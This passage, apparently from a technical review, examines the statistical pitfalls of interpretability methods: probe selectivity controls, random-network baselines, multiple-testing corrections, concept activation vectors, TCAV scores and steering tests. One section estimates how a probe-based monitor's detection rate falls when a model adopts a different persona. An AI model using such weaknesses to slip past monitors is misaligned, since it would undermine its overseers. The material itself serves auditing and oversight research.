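A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on a control task with randomly assigned labels has a selectivity of 5 points, which is weaker evidence than scores of 95% and 70%. In one set of experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Probes on two layers of ELMo, an early language model, had nearly the same accuracy but very different selectivity. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

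In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the random-label control gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. That makes the control a different and rather trivial kind of task, at which a probe that only memorises does best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the network's activations as well as on the probe, which is a reason to run the untrained-network check too.

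A control works best when it reproduces the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to sort activations from language models' written reasoning into successes and failures. Success rates varied with the position in the reasoning, so a probe that detected only position could have scored well. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke every other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

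The simplest control for an axis computed by subtracting averages is a set of random directions. This comparison revealed the problem with the persona axes for lying described earlier.

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks return convincing explanations even when the network's weights are random. It compares this weakness to that of a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number and some passed by chance.

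The paper proposes running the whole analysis again on B copies of the network with random weights. The p-value, which is the chance of a score this good if training made no difference, is then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

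The first trial used BERT, an early language model from Google, and linear probes that separated favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from 100 randomised copies at any layer, although it came closer in the later ones. Probes can work on the randomised copies because random layers scramble a word's numbers but still give "awful" a pattern of its own, which a probe can learn to associate with bad reviews.

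In a second trial, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160m, a small open language model, represented their names. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but most of the location information that probes could read was already in the word vectors.

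How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to flag angry messages can use information from the word vectors, but someone who claims that a model has learned to recognise when it is being tested needs to show what the trained network adds, by comparing its score with the untrained network's rather than with 0.5.

### Testing a thousand axes at once

Suppose an auditor records a model's activations in two sets of conversations and checks which of the 1,036 published axes differ between them, counting any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. If there is no real difference on any axis, the expected number of findings is

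1,036 × 0.05 = 51.8.

About 52 named concepts would then appear to distinguish the two sets by chance. An auditor who also tries all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B runs 37,296 tests and can expect about 1,865 false findings.

These averages hold even though many of the axes overlap, but the overlap makes the actual count vary widely. One chance difference along a direction that hundreds of axes share can push them all past the threshold together. The auditor may find nothing, or several hundred related concepts that seem to form a coherent pattern.

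The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/1,036, or about 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. By the formula above, a p-value that low requires at least 20,719 random repetitions, which is feasible for shuffled labels on stored activations but not for untrained networks.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is milder because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. When the p-values are sorted from smallest to largest, the cutoff is the last one, in position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/1,036. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so no axis can pass unless at least 206 do.

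*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such errors as the easy case. It mainly argues that the available evidence often fits more than one explanation, in which case better statistics on the same evidence will not help. For example, two of the eight-story axes in the previous section could both sort new stories well while pointing in quite different directions. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence. For an axis, that could mean reporting how much the direction changes when recomputed from other samples.

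The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its answer to the objection that better methods will fix these failures without a general statistical programme. It exempts exploratory work from that programme because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. An auditor can therefore search a thousand axes, as long as they then test the promising ones on new data.

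### Axes from different data

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. They used each set of CAVs to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

| Concept | AUROC with ADE20k | AUROC with Pascal | Cosine between the two CAVs |
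|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Bag | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |

Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, but the average cosine between the two versions of each CAV was only about 0.08. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

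Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons using ADE20k and again using Pascal, and 60 received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A third method explained the prediction "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, and by playthings and roads with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the datasets have different contents. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and only the Pascal explanation of "corn field" mentions dogs.

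The classifier may cause some of the disagreement between CAVs, because its direction depends on the noise it has to cancel, as in the praise example, and the two collections may contain different noise. An auditor with two collections should also compute each axis as a difference of means, then score every axis on the collection it was not built from to see whether the disagreement affects detection.

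Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data and checking that a concept is easier to learn than the prediction it is supposed to explain. One explanation in their study used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors to explain "bathroom", but all of these were harder to learn from a network's activations than "bathroom" itself. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably does not identify bathrooms by first finding a toilet.

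### Axes built on the default assistant

For chat models, one source of variation is the character the model is playing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models can take on many personas but normally default to the helpful assistant that their later training cultivates. Researchers usually compute axes for character traits while the model is in this default state.

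*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether such axes stay the same by prompting models to adopt other personas and extracting the trait vectors again. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well probes worked. A probe built on the default assistant may therefore lose accuracy as the model moves away from that persona, which is when an auditor most needs it.

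A monitor that uses the assistant's axis could miss many more cases under a new persona, even if its AUROC still looks respectable. Suppose that, under the new persona, replies with and without a trait lie 3 standard deviations apart along that persona's own axis, and that the cosine between this axis and the assistant's is 0.6. The gap along the assistant's axis is then only 1.8 standard deviations. If the noise is bell-shaped and equal in every direction, switching from the persona's axis to the assistant's lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.90. At a cut-off that allows 1% false alarms, the share of cases caught falls from 75% to 30%.

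A probe can still work when the persona changes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted and steered the choices of quite different personas, including an evil one whose preferences tended to run opposite to the assistant's. The model may represent "I prefer this" along a direction that personas share, even though they prefer different tasks. But Gilg and colleagues report that only some preference information transfers, and a preference is a different kind of concept from a trait. An auditor should therefore recompute each axis under several personas and test the original cut-off on each. A low reading on the assistant axis during use could also indicate that trait probes are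 outside the conditions in which they were checked.

### Overlap with related concepts

An axis can pass every check so far and still measure two concepts at once. Nicolson and colleagues studied this entanglement with Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes that let them control which properties occurred together. They trained one network on images where colour and shape were independent, a second on images where only triangles could be red, and a third on images where all triangles, and nothing else, were red. The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs was not positive in the first network and slightly positive in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

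Mutually exclusive concepts tended to have negative cosines. A "red" CAV in these networks therefore also means "not blue" and "not green".

Entanglement can create a false finding about what influences a decision. In the second network, the class "striped triangle" had nothing to do with colour, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images. Yet a sensitivity test indicated that "red" made the class more likely, because the step along "red" was partly a step along "triangle". Nicolson and colleagues recommend a table of cosines between all the axes in a study, which the analyst can compare with the expected relations between the concepts.

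That comparison exposed a further problem in the melanoma study. To improve the weak CAVs, the team replaced the random contrast images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. Held-out accuracy rose to 60–75%. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was now closest to the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", probably because they shared a contrast set. The cosine between them was 0.11, while "regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative cosine with every other concept.

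The directions for regular and irregular structures can be similar because both are measured from "absent". Suppose the average activations for regular, irregular and absent structures form an equilateral triangle. The arrows from "absent" to the other two corners then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even though "regular" is as far from "irregular" as it is from "absent". Contrasting regular with irregular structures directly would remove the part the arrows share. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could support meaningful sensitivity scores.

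### Image position and layer

In many image networks, each layer keeps a grid that roughly preserves the layout of the picture. If most of the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV may come to mean "stripes on the left". To see this, Nicolson and colleagues fold the CAV back into its grid and compute its length at each position:

S(row, column) = √(Σ v(row, column, channel)²),

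where the sum runs over the channels. An even map suggests that position does not matter, while a bright patch shows where the axis gets its information.

In the melanoma study, the maps for clinical signs were brightest in the centre, where the lesion was. The map for "dark borders", a feature of the photograph rather than of the skin, was bright mainly along the top. Randomly flipping the example images improved the accuracy of the "dark borders" CAV but hardly changed its map, so the network itself may treat the top border differently. CAVs can also test for position directly. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high sensitivity scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

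CAVs for the same concept at two different layers generally cannot have the same effect. Nicolson and colleagues prove that their effects can match for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a common operation replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising an entry from 2 to 3 then raises the output by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 leaves the output at zero, so no single vector at the later layer can match both changes.

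Sensitivity results can contradict each other across layers. In one Elements network, "cross" seemed to make the class "solid red square" more likely at one layer and less likely at the next, though CAVs at each layer detected shapes with over 93% accuracy. To measure agreement between layers, Nicolson and colleagues take the share q of layers where the concept's score exceeds that of random CAVs and compute |2(q − 0.5)|. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight agree, and 0 if they split evenly.

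The average score for agreement between layers was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. However, 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the photograph results scored 0.5 or less, which means at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The remedy is to compute the axis at several layers and report all the results. In the melanoma study, a ruler in the photograph seemed to make a malignant classification more likely at one layer and less likely at another. The two CAVs were almost equally accurate, so the team drew no conclusion about rulers.

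### Pushing along the axis

None of these checks shows that the network uses the concept. Showing this requires a steering test, in which the output should change as we would expect from the axis's name.

A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a language model, so a positive result also needs a control that repeats the test with random vectors of the same length. The effect may also come from another concept, since pushing along "red" also pushes along "triangle" if the two vectors overlap. To check this, one can subtract from the "red" vector its component along "triangle" and push again. If the effect disappears, it came from the shared part.

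A negative result is also ambiguous, because a network may be using a signal even when erasing it changes nothing. Suppose a network refuses a request when either of two separate signals indicates danger. If both do, erasing one won't stop the refusal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as the main weakness of causal methods, because redundant pathways are common in large networks. It proposes a richer set of interventions, such as changing each signal separately and then both together.

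### Concepts that need more than one direction

Sometimes no single axis can pass this check, because the concept does not lie along a line. The best-documented case is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar sparse-autoencoder directions and found groups in which the days formed a circle, in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Months formed circles too.

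If Monday is day 0, the position of day k is

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday (k = 1) and Sunday (k = 6), so an axis along it cannot separate them. A different axis would separate those two days, but no single axis preserves the order of the whole cycle.

Engels and colleagues also defined a feature with several dimensions as irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. They tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In the early layers, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle and setting everything else to its average changed the answer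 almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 had the circles but got only eight day problems right, so a model that has a representation can't necessarily use it for the task.

It is unclear how common multidimensional concepts are. Engels and colleagues found few they could interpret and could not say whether more exist. Fel, Kowal and Byun, writing for the interpretability company Goodfire, report that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multidimensional. They looked for multidimensional blocks from the start, which may partly explain the difference.

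One response is to replace the axis with a region. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, consider a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the tigers lie at (1, 1), the zebras at (−1, −1), the lions at (1, −1) and the cows at (−1, 1), the network can separate each species from the others with a straight line. But the striped animals and the plain ones both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and no straight line separates the two groups.

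Their method scores each new activation by its average similarity to the concept examples minus its average similarity to the contrast set. Similarity falls with distance, so an activation near the tigers or the zebras scores high. The concept's region is roughly where the score is positive, and in practice a classifier with a curved boundary identifies it. On handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, these classifiers detected concepts substantially better than linear ones, especially in the later layers.

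Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the share of each class that falls inside the region with the share that has the concept according to human labels. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for CAV sensitivity scores. The comparison favours regions, because a sensitivity score measures whether the concept affects the model's prediction, not how often the concept is present. A probe with a curved boundary can also memorise more easily, so the random-label control matters more. Curved boundaries are not always necessary. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's own study of prostate cancer grades, a straight boundary was 90–100% accurate.

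A region does not provide a single vector for steering. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use a subspace with soft edges instead. They collect activations for both sides of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, and compute the matrix R of average products between entries. The conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and α sets how much to keep. Along a direction where the activations have average squared size σ, the conceptor multiplies by σ/(σ + α⁻²). With α = 10, a direction with σ = 1 keeps 99% of its size, one with σ = 0.01 keeps half and one with σ = 0.0001 keeps 1%. Steering multiplies the activation by C, or blends the result with the original, where ordinary steering adds a vector.

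Conceptors extend the overlap check to subspaces. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular subspaces) to 1 (identical ones), sentiment overlapped with political leaning by about 0.19 and with depression by about 0.34. Conceptors can also be combined logically, where I − C means "not C". On multiple-choice questions, the combination "abortion and not LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22.

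In tests on 500 new prompts, conceptor steering moved Gemma-2-2B's output towards the sentiment concept in 68% of cases, against 56% for the two methods that add a vector. The difference was smaller for political leaning, at 53% against 50%. Conceptor steering produced degenerate text in 13% of settings in its blended form and 38% with full replacement, compared with 30% and 58% for the additive methods. The additive methods pooled both sides of each concept, so the tests did not compare conceptors with the usual vector, which runs from one side to the other. Conceptors had no advantage at layers where the concept was nearly one-dimensional.

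A conceptor's main drawback for an auditor is that it is much less specific than an axis. With α = 10, the sentiment conceptor for Gemma-2-2B kept the equivalent of 196 directions, and its 200 training sentences could span at most 200. It therefore keeps sentiment along with much of the sentences' style and context, which the additive vector discards.

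## Testing whether a classifier's decisions depend on a concept

A steering test can show whether a network uses a concept, but a large push may produce activations that the network never has in normal use. In 2017, Kim and colleagues proposed a test for classifiers, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a very small step along a concept axis would raise a class's score. It repeats the measurement on many examples of that class. The method needs only a score that changes smoothly with the activations, so researchers have also adapted it to language models.

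### From one photograph to a score

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an image network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The auditor first chooses a layer and computes the CAV for "striped" there. The calculation then uses these symbols:

- x is a photograph of a zebra, and a is its activation at the chosen layer.
- h(a) is the network's score for "zebra", as a function of that activation. It is the logit, the number a network gives a class before it converts its scores into probabilities.
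- v is the CAV, scaled to length 1.
- ε is the length of a small step along v.

The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes, for this photograph, is

S(x) = limit as ε → 0 of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit changes with each entry of the activation, and standard software computes it in one pass. If the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.2, so a small step towards "striped" would lower the zebra logit.

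The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

If 80 of 100 photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means a step towards stripes nearly always raises the zebra score, and 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. Suppose the 80 positive sensitivities are all 0.01 and the 20 negative ones are all −5. The average sensitivity is (80 × 0.01 − 20 × 5)/100 = −0.992, so on average stripes count against "zebra", yet the score is still 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the positive values were 5 and the negative ones −0.01. A concept with a score of 0.9 can therefore matter much less than one with a score of 0.7. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could include the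 sizes, and an auditor should at least report the average sensitivity beside the score.

At the last layer before the logits, the score carries even less information. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and all the sensitivities are equal. The score can therefore only be 0 or 1, however weak the effect.

### Repeated runs and the significance test

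Since even random pictures yield a CAV, and therefore a score, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random contrast pictures each time. They then test whether the average score differs from 0.5, using

t = (m − 0.5) / (s/√n),

where m is the average score, s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. They count departures in either direction and apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the threshold for significance. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, this test removed a CAV for "dotted" that had given a high score for zebras at one layer. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

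With 500 runs, however, even a very small difference from 0.5 is statistically significant. If the average score is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.2, t is about 3.4 and the p-value is below 0.001, although the concept has almost no consistent effect.

More seriously, a meaningless concept can pass the test because every run uses the same concept pictures. If the "concept" is one fixed batch of random pictures, the batch will differ slightly from the average picture by chance, and that difference recurs in all 500 runs. At the last layer, with a CAV computed as a difference of means, contrast batches the same size as the concept batch, and normally distributed noise, the average score for such a concept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About nine in ten such concepts would then pass the test at a threshold of 0.025.

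The remedy is to run the procedure on many batches of random pictures, treating each batch as a concept, and to check that the real concept's average score lies outside the range of the random concepts' average scores. Yeh and colleagues likewise define relevance by comparing a concept's score with those of random concepts rather than with 0.5.

### Image classifiers and a known answer

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and the later Inception V3. They tested colours, textures, objects, genders and races, none of which the networks had learned to label. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for "fire engine" and of Siberian huskies for "dogsled". Others suggested bias: "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and one racial group to "ping-pong ball". For "dumbbell", "arms" mattered more than the other concepts. Earlier researchers had found the same link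 when an arm appeared in an image they generated to excite the network's dumbbell neuron.

These results are plausible, but nobody knew what the networks relied on, so Kim and colleagues built a case with an approximately known answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and added a one-word caption at the bottom of each. They made four versions of this dataset. In one, the caption always named the object, and in the other three, a random word replaced the correct one in some or all of the images. They trained one network on each version and then measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. Accuracy should drop if the network relied on the caption, but not if it relied on the object.

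For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the object's TCAV score was high in all four. For cucumbers, the reliance varied, and both the object's TCAV score and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish an object from a caption, but the test is fairly easy because the two concepts look nothing alike and occupy different parts of the image.

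### People reading saliency maps

The usual alternative at the time was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a class score. Kim and colleagues tested whether people could answer the caption question from such maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the four networks, they used the one whose captions were always right and the one whose captions were always random.

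Each worker did six tasks about a single network, covering the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, then rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales. Workers identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right concept, the other kind did not.

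Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people almost always answered correctly when given TCAV scores, but the original paper doesn't describe showing people those scores. Its experiment shows that people could not work out the answer from saliency maps. Its evidence for TCAV is that the computed scores agreed with the accuracy test.

### Diabetic retinopathy

The paper's medical case is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues computed TCAV scores for these signs and compared them with a medical expert's knowledge.

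At grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one with no diagnostic value at that grade. At grade 1, the model departed from medical practice, with a fairly high score for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade and appears more often at grade 2. The model also often graded mild cases as grade 2, which is consistent with giving this sign too much weight. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less importance at grade 1.

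TCAV suggested a specific explanation for a known error, but nobody confirmed it by correcting the sign's influence and checking whether the errors fell. The comparison also relied on a single expert.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied concept axes outside image classification. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, so any human concepts in its network cannot have come from human data. Given a position, the network estimates the expected result, called the value, and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search program uses both to choose a move.

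McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took many from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They did not compute TCAV scores. Instead they trained linear probes, close relatives of CAVs, to predict each concept's value c from the activation z. For concepts with a continuous value, the probe minimised

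average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|),

where w, b and λ have the same roles as in ridge regression. Penalising absolute values instead of squares drives most weights to zero, so the probe must find the concept in a small part of the 16,384 entries at each of the network's 20 blocks. For these concepts the team used 100,000 positions from human games for training and 30,000 for testing. They measured success as r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.

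They repeated this at every block and at many points during a million training steps, which showed what the network had learned, when and where. They used the same positions and fitting procedure each time, so any rise in the probes' accuracy had to come from the network. As controls, they trained some probes with the raw board as input and others to predict random values.

To see how the concepts related to the value the network assigned to a position, they also predicted that value from a weighted sum of the concepts and tracked the weights over training.

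| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 16,000 | Material, meaning the worth of the pieces on the board, starts to predict the network's value |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to predict it too, and probes for many concepts begin to improve |
| 25,000–60,000 | The network adopts standard openings |
| From 64,000 | Probes from block 10 on predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 |
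| After 128,000 | The weights of the pieces approach the values that chess players commonly give them |

The network learned the value of pieces before subtler ideas, as human beginners do, and learned openings only after it had a basic grasp of material. Its opening play changed abruptly. At the start of training, it gave the four most common replies to the king's-pawn opening, 1. e4, a combined probability of 20%, as expected if all 20 legal moves were equally likely. Soon after step 25,000, it gave them 80%. Probes on a second training run showed concepts developing in much the same way, although McGrath and colleagues warn that the timing depends on the training settings.

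As a separate check, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied samples of 100 games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He did this before seeing the probe results. He judged that the network improved mainly in understanding material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and mainly in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000. By 128,000 steps, it was better at identifying which attacks would succeed. This order agrees well with the one in the table.

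AlphaZero's learning resembled human learning in other respects, but its choice of first move became less varied during training, while recorded human play became more varied over five centuries. AlphaZero began with all first moves equally likely, whereas the earliest recorded human games overwhelmingly opened with 1. e4.

Probes for threats were most accurate at an early block and much less accurate later, which suggests that the network uses threats as an intermediate step. An analyst who looked only at the last layer would miss them. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate kept getting more accurate through the network, so the network apparently looks at least one move ahead without the search program.

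McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show correlation, not causation. Testing for causation by changing one concept at a time is difficult in chess. If a queen is pinned, meaning it shields its king from attack, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, so two concepts change at once.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combined probes with tests of play on a version of AlphaZero trained on the board game Hex. The model learned to use every helpful concept tested to win games, but it still made moves that could not affect the game in 25% of the tests designed to detect them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reversed the approach of the chess study by extracting concepts that humans had not named and testing whether four leading grandmasters could learn them from puzzles.

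### Local dependence and causes

A high TCAV score supports only the claim that, at the tested layer, a small step along the concept vector raises the class score for most examples of the class. This claim relies on a linear approximation that holds only near each example's activation.

A low TCAV score therefore does not rule out dependence on the concept. Suppose stripes of strength s add 4 × min(s, 1) to the zebra logit, and every zebra in the test set has s = 2. Making the stripes slightly stronger or weaker would not change the logit, so every sensitivity is zero and so is the TCAV score. But removing the stripes would lower the logit by 4.

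A high score does not establish a cause either, as Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, showed in a paper that Been Kim, the lead author of the TCAV paper, co-wrote. They define the causal effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over images and "do" means setting the concept while leaving everything else in the image alone. To measure this exactly, they generated pictures of a single bar. The class was whether the bar was horizontal or vertical, and the concept was whether it was red or green. They trained classifiers on sets in which colour and class were correlated, then recoloured test images and recorded the change in output.

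| Horizontal bars that were red | Vertical bars that were red | Causal effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The neutral value is 0 for the causal effect and 0.5 for TCAV. Even allowing for this, TCAV's score in the first row is a false alarm, since colour had no effect on the output. Goyal and colleagues attribute such errors to the correlation between colour and class. TCAV may also contribute by counting only the signs of sensitivities, so that tiny positive ones count in full. The same error occurred when the team pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. In the least biased set, the object had a causal effect of 0.13 and a TCAV score of 0.72.

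Their alternative is to train a generative model that produces pairs of images differing only in the concept. On the bars, the better of two versions estimated every effect to within 0.05 of its true value. For real photographs, an auditor would need a generator that can change one concept without changing others, which is hard to guarantee.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, traced a similar error to the auditor's own data. They trained a network to recognise skin cancers without adding the outline of a microscope lens to any of the training images. They then audited it with images in which they had added this artefact mainly to melanomas. The network could not have learned to rely on the artefact, yet importance scores computed from CAVs stayed high because the artefact was correlated with melanoma in the test images.

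Their own method divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome, so a concept that only occurs alongside another is assigned little of the variance. It attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the artefact. When they trained networks with the artefact in up to 90% of melanoma images, its share at the output rose from about zero to 43%. The method still depends on the auditor's list of concepts, but it also measures how much variance the list leaves unexplained.

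### How reliable the scores are

Correlated data would bias a TCAV score even if every run agreed. The scores also vary between runs, so an analyst might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and they confirmed this on images, tables, text and combined image-text models. But the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, so collecting more random pictures may not help. This is probably because some examples have a sensitivity at or near zero, where a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of the sensitivity. They recommend dividing the random pictures among many runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

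Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, prefer to change the score. They compute one CAV from all the pictures and replace each yes-or-no count with

Φ(S(x)/τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard error of the sensitivity and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability between 0 and 1. A sensitivity 0.1 standard errors above zero counts as 0.54 instead of 1, and one three standard errors above zero counts as 0.999. In tests on bird photographs, the usual score from a single CAV was consistently the most variable. The two recommendations are compatible, since averaging many runs suits the original score and a single large run suits the smooth one.

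The smooth score reflects how certain the sign of the effect is, not how much the concept matters. With enough pictures, even a tiny effect scores almost 1. Smoothing also doesn't remove confounding. On the bird photographs, a CAV computed from all species pooled could give quite different results from one that balanced the species.

The classifier used to compute the CAV also affects the scores. *E-TCAV* (2026) attributes much of the variation in scores to it, and reports that the variation fell substantially when the pattern-based CAV replaced the usual support vector machine.

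In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of whether TCAV finds the right concept. They trained 16 control networks, each to detect one of four signs that doctors look for in skin lesions. They matched the training images on six other signs, so the target sign was almost the only systematic difference. A sound method should rank the target sign first, and their version of TCAV did so reliably for 11 of the 16 networks. The five exceptions were all four vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and one of the 12 convolutional networks, an older type.

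The version in Captum, a widely used software library, failed on all three control networks when tested with its default settings. Its scores were exactly 0 or 1 in 95.8% of cases, which happens when all examples of a class have sensitivities of the same sign. Even with the team's own version, the concept rankings for two networks that differed only in their random starting point had an average correlation of just 0.32.

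A rival method that generated images with more or less of each sign identified the target in all 16 networks, with an average correlation of 0.88. However, it had failed an earlier test because of a badly designed control, and its generator often changed several signs at once. The labels for the 16 networks also came from a model rather than from doctors.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so it could not have learned to recognise the disease. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical figure for the real melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit the researchers had set in advance. Before trusting a TCAV result, an auditor can run the same checks by training a few networks with a known target and several on shuffled labels, then analysing them in the same way as the network under audit.

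## Auditing a language model's decisions for bias

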